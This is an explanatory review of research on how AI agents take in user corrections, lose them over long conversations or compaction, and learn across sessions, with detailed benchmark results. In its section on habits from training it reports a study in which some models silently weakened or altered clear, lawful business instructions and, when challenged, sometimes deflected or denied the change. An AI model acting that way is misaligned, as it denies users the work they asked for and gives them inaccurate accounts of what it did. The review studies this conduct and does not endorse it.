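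Half the suggestions were right, so Opus's rate of 21% means that it accepted at most 42% of the true corrections. By the same arithmetic, Sonnet accepted at least 56% of the false ones. Judged on sycophancy alone, Opus looks far better. When the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus still adopted only 27%, and Sonnet 98%. The prompts asked only for the letter of the answer. Lee's results suggest that both models might have been better at telling true corrections from false ones if they had been given room to reason.

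Shapira and colleagues argue that models give in mainly because they put too much weight on claims in their context, rather than to please the user. The models gave in about as often when the prompt said that only an independent grader would see the answer. Warning models against deferring to the user also made them less likely to accept reliable sources.

Training a model to resist wrong suggestions can also make it less likely to accept valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models. Before any intervention, the models abandoned between 17.1% and 73.6% of their right answers when a user suggested a wrong one, and corrected between 53.7% and 64.1% of their wrong answers when given a note with real evidence. The models were then trained to hold firm. On a set of fact-checking questions, this training reduced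 the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B abandoned right answers by 32.9 points, but it also reduced the rate at which the model corrected wrong ones by about 50 points. Training the models both to resist wrong suggestions and to accept valid corrections reduced this conflict but did not remove it.

For a coding agent, a bad test works like a false correction. In *ExecCritic* (2026), an agent fixed 61.2% of real software faults with no tests to guide it. Tests written by a weaker model lowered that to 57.3% because they did not reliably capture what the repair was supposed to do. Tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 65.3%. A user can also introduce an error directly. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), researchers inserted wrong edits into the code while an agent was working, as if a user had made them. Of the runs that failed, 63.3% still contained the conflicting code at the end. The agents did not reliably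 reread code that had changed since they last looked at it.

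## Why does a corrected error return later in the same conversation?

Recurrence is the return of an error after a user has corrected it. It can happen even when the agent has accepted the correction and acted on it. For example, the programmer's agent might reset the test database before its second and third migrations, as she asked, but later in the same session run the sixth without a reset.

Her correction added one sentence to the record that the harness sends to the model and removed nothing. Before the sixth migration, the model therefore receives its original command, which lacked the reset, along with the error message, her sentence, the later commands, and perhaps a few hundred pages of code and test output. It has to work out again that her sentence overrides the original command. It may instead copy that command, give her sentence too little weight, or follow a habit from training.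 If compaction has replaced the record with a summary, her sentence may be missing.

### The wrong answer stays in the context

A model may copy its own mistakes, as the small models in *Feedback That Backfires* copied failed commands. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) used questions about videos to measure how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. The model received 24 frames and a vague question, such as which object the user was thinking of. Two to seven true clues, such as that the object collides with something blue, then identified the answer.

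When all the clues came as a list in one message, 18 models kept on average 97.0% of the accuracy they had with an ordinary paragraph. That average fell to 75.2% when the clues came one per turn, even though the frames stayed in context throughout.

The researchers then edited the recorded conversations and had six of the models answer the last turn again. Deleting a model's earlier replies raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Planting a wrong answer lowered accuracy, from 44.6% to 15.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, but only from 48.2% to 46.0% for GPT-4.1.

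The earlier replies also seem to have made the models rely less on the video. Hiding the frames that contained the evidence hurt performance much less when the clues came one per turn, and deleting the replies made the models sensitive to those frames again. A coding agent that works this way would rely on its earlier diagnosis when it should reread the error log.

Telling a model to distrust something in its context does not fully cancel the effect. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added a hint to multiple-choice questions, saying that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the answer was X. In three families of open models, the hint raised the log-odds of X by a roughly constant amount *c*. If *p* is the probability the model gives X without the hint and *q* the probability with it, then

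log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) ≈ log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *c*.

With *c* = 1, a probability of 50% becomes 73%, and one of 5% becomes about 13%. The shift persisted when the prompt described the hint's source as inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it. A rejected answer left in the context may act like such a hint. If so, it would do the most harm where the model is already unsure. This is only an analogy, because the hints came from the prompt, not from the model's own replies.

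*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (2026) gave models instructions that conflicted with patterns already in the context. Every model it tested switched at some point from following the instruction to continuing the pattern. Flagging the pattern and letting the model reason first both helped, but neither removed the effect. If this holds for agents, a model is less likely to follow a correction that comes after ten bad migrations than one that comes after the first.

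### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Much of this research builds on an experiment about incomplete instructions. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 instructions into pieces. One instruction was a school mathematics problem that asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time, and the melting may come last. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will say three hours. When it learns about the melting, it has to replace that answer with five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

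A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn, in its own words. The tasks were to write Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents, and to solve mathematics problems. Fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each instruction ten times in each format.

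Splitting the instructions across several messages lowered scores by 39% on average. Giving the models the same pieces as a list in one message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Laban and Hayashi measured lost ability and lost reliability separately. For each instruction, they defined a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score over ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. In split conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, which left a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction about 50 points apart. The models could mostly still do the tasks, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went.

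Models may perform worse over several turns for a few reasons. They answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on their own wrong attempts. They also wrote long replies, which introduced more assumptions, and gave too much weight to the first and last turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed no such decline on a translation task, where each new turn only added sentences to translate. The trouble seems to arise when new information changes an answer the model has already given.

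This is only indirect evidence about correction. The simulated user supplied the next fact, and the error that persisted was an early guess the model made before it had the facts it needed. A user who says that three hours is wrong because some of the snowballs melt gives a much clearer signal.

The effect has since weakened, but it was still present in autumn 2026. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in September with the same six kinds of task, in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. When the instructions came in pieces, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for the older GPT-4o, and 0.224, the largest drop, for Qwen3-14B. In November, Queen and Zou (2026) reported in *The shelf life of LLM findings* that they had rerun 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They list trouble with multi-turn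 instructions among the findings that have weakened.

The size of the loss also depends on the task. OpenAI's o3 lost over a third of its score in the 2025 experiment but only 6.3 points in the video experiment, where the average loss was 21.8. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* that presenting the answer options for clinical questions over several turns reduced performance by up to 30% on average across 17 models. Models that had at first declined to answer switched to wrong suggestions about as often as to right ones.

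Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is to fix. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a gap between what users express and what models understand. It argues that larger models alone will not close the gap, and proposes a separate component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) did without such a component. They trained small models to respond to information split across several messages as the same model would if it received everything in one message. These models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. Training can apparently remove most of this weakness, at least on such tasks.

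### One sentence among thousands

A correction can also have too little effect while it is still in the context. Earlier models often missed facts in the middle of long texts, but Queen and Zou classify that failure as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remains. Finding the programmer's sentence is therefore probably not the main difficulty for a recent model.

The model must also keep track of which statement is current. *When Context Changes* (2026) tests this with a user who says that visual explanations work best and later says that they prefer reading. Another message mentions that the visual preference is no longer current. Moving this reminder closer to the final question raised how often Qwen2.5-7B returned to the old preference from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never returned to it. With a weak model, it may therefore be safer to restate the right answer without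 repeating the wrong one.

Some models understand a rule and still fail to apply it at the right moment. In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), agents worked under a rule that meant reading certain records had a downside. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet read such records anyway, though their behaviour afterwards showed that they understood the rule. Adding one sentence to the rule to spell out what it implied removed a third to a half of these violations. Attaching that sentence to every record removed most of them, but nothing the researchers tried helped GPT-4o mini.

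The programmer might therefore do better to put her reminder in the migration tool's description, which the model reads just before acting. *Seen Is Set in Stone* proposes this as an untested hypothesis and notes that an earlier benchmark found no measurable effect from similar hints.

### Habits from training

Her sentence also competes with what the model learned to do in training. This is likely why coding models kept proposing a standard component in place of Karpathy's own routine.

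In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 business tasks with clear, lawful instructions, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or changed the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with Gemini 4 Neon the highest at 13.8%. In legal tasks, the two Claude models did it 70.8% of the time.

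AlShikh then pushed back on 65 of the Claude overrides over four turns. The model admitted in 75.4% of cases that it had substituted its own judgment, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The overrides came in first drafts, so they are not recurrences of a corrected error. But admitting an override doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that added a caveat to one contract can add it to the next.

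### What compaction does to a correction

When compaction replaces earlier conversation with a summary, it can remove a correction entirely. Salle and colleagues found that summaries often lose instructions about how to work, and most corrections of an agent's conduct are instructions of this kind. A script that the agent wrote before the correction may still contain the mistake, so an agent that continues from the summary can find the error without any record of the correction.

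A summary can also mention a correction without preserving it as an instruction. "Reset the test database before each migration" might become "the test database was reset", which describes a finished step rather than a requirement for every later migration.

Compaction could help in one respect, since the model can't copy failed attempts that the summary leaves out. The best summary for this purpose would state the rule without repeating the mistake.

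### Changes that the user only implies

Users often mention a change that makes an earlier instruction out of date and expect the model to infer that the instruction no longer applies. If the programmer says her team now uses a tool that builds a clean database for every run, a colleague would stop resetting the database.

A December 2026 study tested nine models on 27,720 items about revised preferences. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an AI-written summary on a news site, reports the main results. The models followed a changed preference almost perfectly when users stated the change outright. When an event only implied the change, they acted on it in 2.2% to 13.3% of cases, which is worse than guessing. People scored 93.3% on the same questions.

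The models had not lost the information in a long context, and more computation did not solve the problem. Some models correctly worked out in their reasoning what the event meant for the user, but they were no more likely to act on it than models that had not.

Presenting the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 points. Assistants may therefore do considerably better in everyday use, and the low scores are not a fixed limit on what models can infer. But even adding 52 points to the highest reported score would give only about 65%, well short of the human result. The conversational wording also led models to make the opposite error, overriding preferences that users had stated explicitly.

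Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, found a related gap in agents that search the web. The agents had to make recommendations when a recent event, such as a museum's temporary closure, had ruled out an obvious choice. They did up to 27.5 points worse when the request did not mention the event than when it asked about the event directly. In more than half of the failures, they had not searched to check whether the relevant fact had changed. So the programmer would do well to say "stop resetting the database" as well as describe the new tool.

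### Restarting, restating and deleting

Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with all the requirements in a single message. They tested two ways of restating the requirements against this, on four of the six tasks:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| As a list of pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
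| In pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, with all of them repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| In pieces, with the earlier ones repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

A complete list in a new conversation recovered nearly all of the loss. At the end of the old conversation, the same list recovered only about half, and scores were 14 to 18 points lower than with a fresh start. The earlier turns evidently still lowered scores after the model had everything it needed in one place. Making the models' answers less random did not work as well as starting over. Even at the minimum setting, GPT-4o mini was about as unreliable in split conversations as before.

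Restarting is the best supported of these remedies, although both models in the table are old. It has drawbacks that the experiment did not measure: the user loses whatever was useful in the old conversation, and a coding agent's faulty files stay on disk. Laban and Hayashi suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and pasting the result into the new conversation. That saves typing, but the summary can leave out a correction, just as compaction can, so the user should check it.

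Repeating the full question at the end also improved results in the video experiment by 1.6 to 11.7 points. For a rule that applies to many steps, the results from *Seen Is Set in Stone* suggest that a reminder at each step works better than a single restatement.

Deleting the wrong answer is riskier than the video results suggest. Li and colleagues replaced all of a model's replies before the last one with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer the final turn again. On tasks with a pass-or-fail score, this turned 50.9% of failures into successes but 14.7% of successes into failures. The average score over all tasks rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose by 0.223 for calls to software tools but fell by 0.133 for code, perhaps because earlier code is often worth building on.

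Some of the answers fixed by editing might have been correct on a second try anyway. Li and colleagues tested this on 40 conversations from Qwen3-14B, and the edited versions still scored 0.358 higher than versions regenerated without edits.

They also tried replacing one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score, but most single replacements changed nothing and about one in ten made the result worse. How close a reply was to the end of the conversation barely predicted whether replacing it would help. A user who knows which reply introduced the error has a good reason to remove it, but a user who is guessing would probably do better to start again.

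## How can learning be told apart from ability the model already had?

Suppose the programmer's agent needs 12 commands for a typical migration in its first week and eight in its fourth. It may have learned how her database is organized. But the later migrations may have been simpler, or the provider may have replaced the model. When two agents are compared, one may also have been more capable from the start.

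In *Benchtalks #3* (2026), an interview published by Snorkel AI, the data company that helped build Continual Learning Bench, Asawa imagined a GPT-6 and a GPT-7 that are equally good at learning on the job, though GPT-7 is smarter overall. GPT-7 would get the higher total score over a series of tasks, and anyone who looked only at the total would mistake it for the better learner.

In the benchmark's poker task, an agent plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits, such as calling every bet, and can win more by working those habits out. With all earlier hands in context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 340 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand), and GPT-5.4 won 96. When Asawa and colleagues wiped each model's memory after every hand, Sonnet still won about 317, and GPT-5.4 won about 134. Experience therefore added only 23 big blinds to Sonnet's total,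 with a standard error of 20, and may have made GPT-5.4 worse. Without memory, Sonnet still led by 183 big blinds, about three quarters of its 244 lead with memory, because it was the better poker player from the start.

A model may also have seen the test material in training. If its training data included the source code of a public library, it may know where the main functions are before its first task. Comparing the model with a memoryless run of itself removes most of this advantage, because the same weights produce both scores. But the model might recognise the library only after a few tasks and then start using what it had memorised, which would look like learning from experience. It is safest to test models on material they can't have seen.

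Before language models, researchers on continual learning mostly measured transfer and forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained a network on a series of tasks and tested it on all of them after each one. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after later training, so a large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer is how much earlier training helps on a task the network hasn't trained on yet. These measures assume separate rounds of training and testing, which a deployed agent doesn't have. They also don't measure how quickly a system learns from a few examples, which Asawa considers essential.

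In most tests of language models, the model carries nothing over from one question to the next. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* argues that testing a system at its release cannot show how it will change in use.

### Tasks on which experience should help

Researchers can't separate learning from existing ability by giving a model the questions of an existing test one after another. In a talk in August 2026, Asawa used the AIME mathematics competition as an example. Solving the first problem probably won't help someone much with the second, because the problems have no shared structure. If a model's score stayed flat over such a series, the model might be a poor learner, or there might have been nothing to learn.

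Asawa and colleagues therefore built new tasks, each a series of related problems called instances. Each task must have headroom, meaning that any system starts well below the maximum score because success depends on facts that general training could not have supplied. The instances must share some hidden structure, such as the layout of a database, and earlier instances must provide evidence about that structure, for example through error messages. Two of the authors checked each task, and then two or three experts in the field judged whether it was realistic and whether a system with memory should improve at it. Each expert spent an average of 2.14 hours on a round of review.

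The benchmark has 301 instances in six domains:

| Task | Instances | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including those that are silent now |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 issues | The layout and conventions of two codebases |
| Predicting patients' survival | 20 data sets | How patients' traits affect survival from a fictional disease |
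| Querying a database | 40 questions | Table names, units and other quirks |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | The fixed strategy of each opponent |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | Growth rates and price effects in three stores |

The tasks don't meet the conditions equally well. The bug-fixing task uses two public codebases, so the code may have been in the models' training data. In the survival task, the agent never receives a score, so it can learn only by comparing one data set with another.

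### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

In the database task, which resembles a new data engineer's first weeks on the job, the agent answers questions about Amazon products and reviews in three categories: office products, electronics and musical instruments. The database has ten tables, and the agent receives no description of them.

Asawa and colleagues disguised the database contents so that a model could not guess them from its training. The electronics reviews are in a table called g2_reviews, and a column called vrf shows whether a purchase was verified. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while the other categories use dollars. Some columns are decoys, such as an out-of-date average rating that exists for only 30% of office products.

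For each question, the agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong or late answer scores zero. For example, one question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. An agent that remembers the table and column needs one query and scores 0.93, while an agent that has to find them again might need three and score 0.80.

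After question 20, a database migration makes some of this knowledge out of date. The migration adds a new price column but keeps the old one, with its old prices. It adds the suffix "_legacy" to the name of one table of product attributes, removes some of its rows, and creates a new table to replace it. It also splits the date column for musical-instrument reviews into a year and a month, and removes 30% of the original values.

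The old price column is especially likely to mislead the agent because a query on it still runs and returns a plausible number. Asawa explained in his talk that the agent receives notice of the migration and feedback when its answers are wrong. It still has to work out which of its earlier conclusions hold.

### The gain formula

Gain is the score of the stateful run minus the score of the stateless run, which resets the system after every instance. A hard question lowers both scores and prior knowledge raises both, so the subtraction largely cancels these effects.

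The six tasks use different scales, and a system that starts near the maximum has little room to improve. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room that was left:

normalized gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean)

Suppose a system averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, on a task with a maximum score of 1. Its normalized gain is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, so experience closed a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. A stronger system rises from 0.80 to 0.82, for a normalized gain of 0.02/0.20, or 0.10. The first system's raw gain is 7.5 times the second's, but its normalized gain is only 2.5 times as large.

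The stronger system is still the better choice, since it scores 0.82 against 0.55. Gain measures how much experience helped and has to be read alongside the score. The benchmark therefore also reports a normalized reward, which replaces each system's stateless mean in the formula with GPT-5.4's, so that all systems have the same starting point.

Education researchers have long used the same ratio. In 1998, Richard Hake used it to compare ways of teaching physics, based on the test results of some 6,000 students. He compared students before and after a course, whereas Continual Learning Bench compares a system with and without its memory on the same problems. A before-and-after comparison would not work well for an agent whose later tasks may be harder than its earlier ones.

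A system can also show a high gain because its stateless run went badly. In the survival task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the 12 systems tested and also the lowest score. Its total was −1.58 in the stateless run and −0.78 in the stateful run, where zero means doing no better than giving every patient group the average survival rate. Even after this gain, it scored well below the 0.58 and 0.81 that the same model reached without any memory in two other harnesses. Asawa accepts that a system that starts weak can look impressive on gain, so he reports gain, reward and cost together.

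### Stability and plasticity

Two systems can have the same gain for different reasons. One may adapt quickly to a new situation but lose what it knew before, while another may keep its old knowledge but adapt slowly. Stability is the ability to retain and reuse earlier knowledge, and plasticity is the ability to take in something new.

Asawa and colleagues classify a system's gain as stability or plasticity by where it occurs in the series. A task consists of stretches with stable conditions, such as all the consecutive hands against one poker opponent. Gain on the first instance of a stretch counts as stability, because the system has only older experience to draw on. Gain on later instances counts as plasticity, because the system has also had feedback from the current stretch.

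Let *f* be the fraction of instances that come first in a stretch. The stability share of the normalized gain is

*f* × (stateful mean − stateless mean, on first instances) / (maximum − overall stateless mean).

The plasticity share uses the same formula, with 1 − *f* in place of *f* and the remaining instances in place of the first ones, so the two shares add up to the normalized gain. Suppose the system that rises from 0.40 to 0.55 worked through 12 instances in three stretches, which makes *f* 0.25. Its score rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on the first instance of each stretch and from 0.40 to 0.58 on the others. Its stability share is 0.25 × 0.06/0.60 = 0.025 and its plasticity share is 0.75 × 0.18/0.60 = 0.225, so nine-tenths of its gain came from adapting within a stretch.

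On this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, though it adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the systems that kept their full history in context showed the most plasticity. ACE, a memory system, and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability.

A stability share can be low partly because few instances count towards it. The poker opponent changes four times in 120 hands, so only five hands count, and the agent plays the first of those before it has any experience. Even a perfect memory could add only a few percentage points there. In the sales task, three of the 12 instances count. The measure can show which of two systems carries over more of what it learned when the task changes, but a small share does not prove that a system forgot nearly everything.

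In the logs of the sales task, one agent concluded from a score of 0.945 that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It then forecast about 228 sales a year for five years. The next score was slightly lower, at 0.936, so the agent decided it had predicted too few. Its new forecast rose from 321 to 580 over five years. The agent let the latest result override everything it had seen of the New York market. The feedback did not help much, since one score covered 75 forecasts.

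In the survival task, an agent's 15th data set lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent had seen related variables in earlier studies and could have estimated survival from those. Instead, it decided that the groups belonged to a different study, gave all 28 the same figures, and scored almost nothing. The relevant information was in its notes, so a larger memory would not have helped.

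### Results for twelve systems

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and harness, most of them five times on each task. The simplest approach, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, had the highest normalized gain, at 25.4% ± 3.6 points (95% confidence interval). Claude Code with the same model reached 23.9% ± 5.7 points. Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger model, gained only 19.5% with its full history.

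GPT-5.4 allows the widest comparison of memory systems, because it ran in five harnesses:

| Harness for GPT-5.4 | How it retains experience | Normalized gain | Cost of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history | Keeps the whole conversation in context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Codex | Keeps one conversation and compacts it | 14.6% (one run) | $27.20 |
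| ACE | Updates a playbook after each instance | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | Has the model rewrite its own notes | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Keeping everything in context outperformed ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 did just as well for the same money. This only partly supports the paper's conclusion that full context outperforms dedicated memory systems. The comparison also depends on the length of the series. With at most 120 instances, a model can read most or all of its history, and a system that selects or summarises can only lose information. Memory systems are meant for histories too long to keep in context, such as a year of an agent's work.

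Another reason, Asawa suggested in his talk, is that a model may be confident in conclusions it has written into a file, which would make them harder to revise when new information arrives. He offered this as an intuition and had not tested it.

The intervals understate the uncertainty in the results. The researchers ran each system's stateless baseline only once per task, on the grounds that order makes no difference to a system without memory, but a model's score can still vary by chance. In the task-by-task results, the error on each gain equals the error on the score, so it leaves out any noise in the baseline. For GPT-5.4 on the survival task, the stateless total ranged from 0.38 to 1.38 across the five harnesses. That spread is larger than most of the gains measured on this task, though some of it may come from the harnesses themselves. Repeating the stateless runs would be an easy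 improvement.

### Where the 25.4% came from

An average over six very different tasks conceals a good deal. The totals that Asawa and colleagues report for each task make it possible to work out the means and gains for the best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history:

| Task | Stateless mean | Stateful mean | Maximum | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
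| Database | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Radio channels | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Software bugs | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Patients' survival | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
| Poker | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |

The sales task alone supplies almost half of the average. Without it, the mean gain over the other five would be about 16%.

It is also a task in which memory helps in a rather simple way. Each year the agent has to forecast sales for three stores, but it receives only the past year's sales from one of them, and the company discards older data. A stateful agent can save each year's figures and soon has several years from every store, while a stateless agent has to forecast for stores whose sales it has never seen. The radio task is similar, because a stateless agent can't know about a channel that happens to be silent. Asawa and colleagues count any improvement from experience as learning,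 and keeping good records is a useful part of a job. But a gain from record-keeping doesn't show that the agent developed better judgement, which is the improvement Patel saw in his editors.

The poker and survival tasks depend more on drawing conclusions from scattered evidence, and Sonnet gained very little on either. The experts thought the structure of the survival task was learnable, but none of the 12 systems learned it.

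### When the baseline collapses

The database task was meant to show an agent needing fewer and fewer queries as it learned the tables. In Sonnet's results, however, the stateless score often fell to zero, while the stateful score usually stayed above a certain level. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that the gain appeared because the baseline failed, not because the stateful run improved.

The averages support the same conclusion. An agent that answered every question correctly with three queries each would score 0.80, but Sonnet's stateless mean was 0.16. If all its answers had been correct, it would have to have used an average of nearly 13 of its 15 queries per question to score that low, so many of its answers were probably wrong or over budget.

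Going from a wrong answer to a right one is a benefit, and arguably a greater one than saving two queries. An employee who remembers that electronics prices are in cents won't report a total that is a hundred times too high. But the size of the gain doesn't reliably show how long an agent kept learning. A stateful agent could learn one useful fact in the first few questions, such as the names of the tables, and nothing after that, yet still beat a failing baseline for the rest of the series and receive a large gain. An agent that kept learning up to question 40 might receive the same gain.

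The agent might also have learned from earlier questions how the test works, including how to submit an answer before the queries run out, rather than anything about the database. As an additional control, it could first work through similar questions about an unrelated database. If that raised its score on the real questions as much as experience with the real database did, the improvement came from learning how the test works. Epoch AI, a research group, makes a related check when it compares practice at a game with ablated runs, in which the system lacks part of its normal set-up.

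Two simpler changes would also help. The benchmark could report accuracy and the number of queries separately, since a combined score of zero can have several causes. It could also plot the stateful score by itself over questions of similar difficulty, to show whether the agent was still improving at the end.

### A maximum that no learner can reach

The best system's gain of 25.4% is measured against a maximum that learning alone could not reach, so it does not mean the system learned a quarter of what it could have. To reach the maximum in the database task, an agent would have to answer all 40 questions correctly without any exploratory queries, including the first question, when it knows nothing about the tables. In the radio task, it would have to report all 13 channels from the first scan, although eight of them are almost entirely silent until at least the 31st scan.

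A perfect learner would therefore score well below 100%, and nobody has calculated how far below. The poker maximum is more informative because it comes from simulating an expert who knows each opponent's strategy. But this expert still has an advantage over a learner, who must play some hands to work out each strategy. Scores from people doing the same tasks would give a better idea of what is achievable. In November 2026, Asawa and colleagues were still working on these scores for some of the tasks.

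### Newer models and longer series

The series range from 12 to 120 instances, while people in a job continue through hundreds or thousands, as Asawa said in the talk. He left open whether keeping everything in context would still work at that length. The initial tests also didn't include any system that updates its weights. He expects such systems to do better in the long run, but the benchmark doesn't yet provide evidence for or against this.

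All the models date from early 2026 or before, and in late November the public leaderboard of Asawa and colleagues still listed only the same 12 systems. Its averages differ somewhat from those in the paper. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history tied with Claude Code for the highest gain, at 24.1%. For GPT-5.4, the gain was 22.4% with Mem0, 18.9% with the full history and 15.6% with the notepad, which is twice the notepad's figure in the paper. The ranking of these systems changes too much between the paper and the leaderboard to guide the choice of a memory system.

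Asawa told Snorkel AI in June that Anthropic had tried the benchmark with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and found that it outperformed Opus and Sonnet when each managed its own memory, but he gave no scores. According to a second-hand summary, AI Architecture Hub's *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5*, the test used the database task. Sonnet 4.6 mostly recorded its failures along with unverified guesses. Opus 4.7 recorded uncertainties, such as whether a price was in cents, but verified only between 7% and 33% of them. Fable 5 verified up to 73% and turned the results into general rules it could apply to later questions.

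These habits address a common failure in the tests by Asawa and colleagues, holding on to an early guess, so it is plausible that Fable learns better from experience. But Fable is also a stronger model and may simply be better at querying databases. Separating these explanations would require a stateless run of Fable on the same 40 questions.

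## Do saved corrections stop the same mistake in later sessions?

Saving a correction makes the mistake less likely to return, but doesn't reliably prevent it. In tests from 2026, one agent more than doubled its success rate once it saved corrections, while others did slightly worse with their notes than without them. A correction can get lost at several points between one session and the next, and some tests include more of these points than others.

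For the programmer's rule about the test database to work in a new session, the agent first has to notice that her remark is worth keeping and save it as a note. The note has to cover later migrations but not the live database, where a reset would delete customers' data. In the new session, the agent has to find the note and apply it. If her team stops needing the reset, the agent also has to remove the note.

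### Gains by type of task

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, August 2026) measured the combined effect of these stages. It tested personal agents, which keep notes, procedures and session histories for one user, in 26 scenarios with a total of 204 episodes, each a new session. In one scenario, the agent learns in an early episode that a software release freeze has moved from 14 June to 16 June. In a later episode, the user asks for a summary that includes the current freeze date, which that day's material doesn't mention.

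The researchers ran each later episode with and without access to what the agent had saved, and scored both runs from 0 to 1. Hermes, an open-source agent, had these gains with seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6:

| Type of task | What the agent has to do in a later session | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Apply a preference, limit or exception it was told once | 0.23 to 0.37 |
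| Updates | Use a corrected fact or rule in place of the old one | 0.12 to 0.36 |
| Procedures | Repeat a workflow with several steps | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Information gathering | Look up material already in its store before acting | 0.05 to 0.11 |

The update tasks are most similar to the programmer's case. GLM-5.1's score on them rose from 0.53 to 0.90, but MiniMax-M2.7's rose only from 0.50 to 0.62. A fifth of each score depends on how the agent handles tool errors, and the agent can get much of the rest without applying the correction, for example by listing the right action items. A score of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that 62% of corrections lasted.

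The agent harness mattered as much as the model. When Xue and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.7 in other harnesses, its gain on updates ranged from 0.37 in nanobot to −0.13 in Agent-Zero, where access to saved experience made the results worse.

Small differences in these scores deserve some caution because AI models wrote all the scenarios and an AI judge graded the open-ended answers. In nearly a third of 48 samples checked, the judge's score differed from the average human score by more than 0.25.

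### Noticing the mistake and finding its cause

When a user corrects an agent, the user has already noticed the mistake. If nobody comments on a failed attempt, the agent has to notice the mistake itself. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this stage separately. It collected 1,821 recordings of agents working on text adventure games, simulated household chores, web shopping and similar tasks, with notes on what had gone wrong in each. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B then had to determine whether a recording contained a failure, at which steps it happened, and what caused it.

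Both models answered the first question correctly about 94% of the time, but a model that always answered yes would also have done well, because the researchers had chosen recordings that contained failures. On group travel planning, where the mistakes were subtler, the two models scored only 60% and 66%. The models answered all three questions correctly for fewer than 30% of recordings, and they made the most errors on the question about the cause.

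The researchers also tested whether understanding a failure helped an agent avoid a similar one. They gave an agent the recording of a failure, followed by up to nine unrelated recordings, and then put it in a situation just before a similar mistake would occur. For mistakes made at a single step, agents that had diagnosed the original failure fully correctly avoided the mistake 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the rest.

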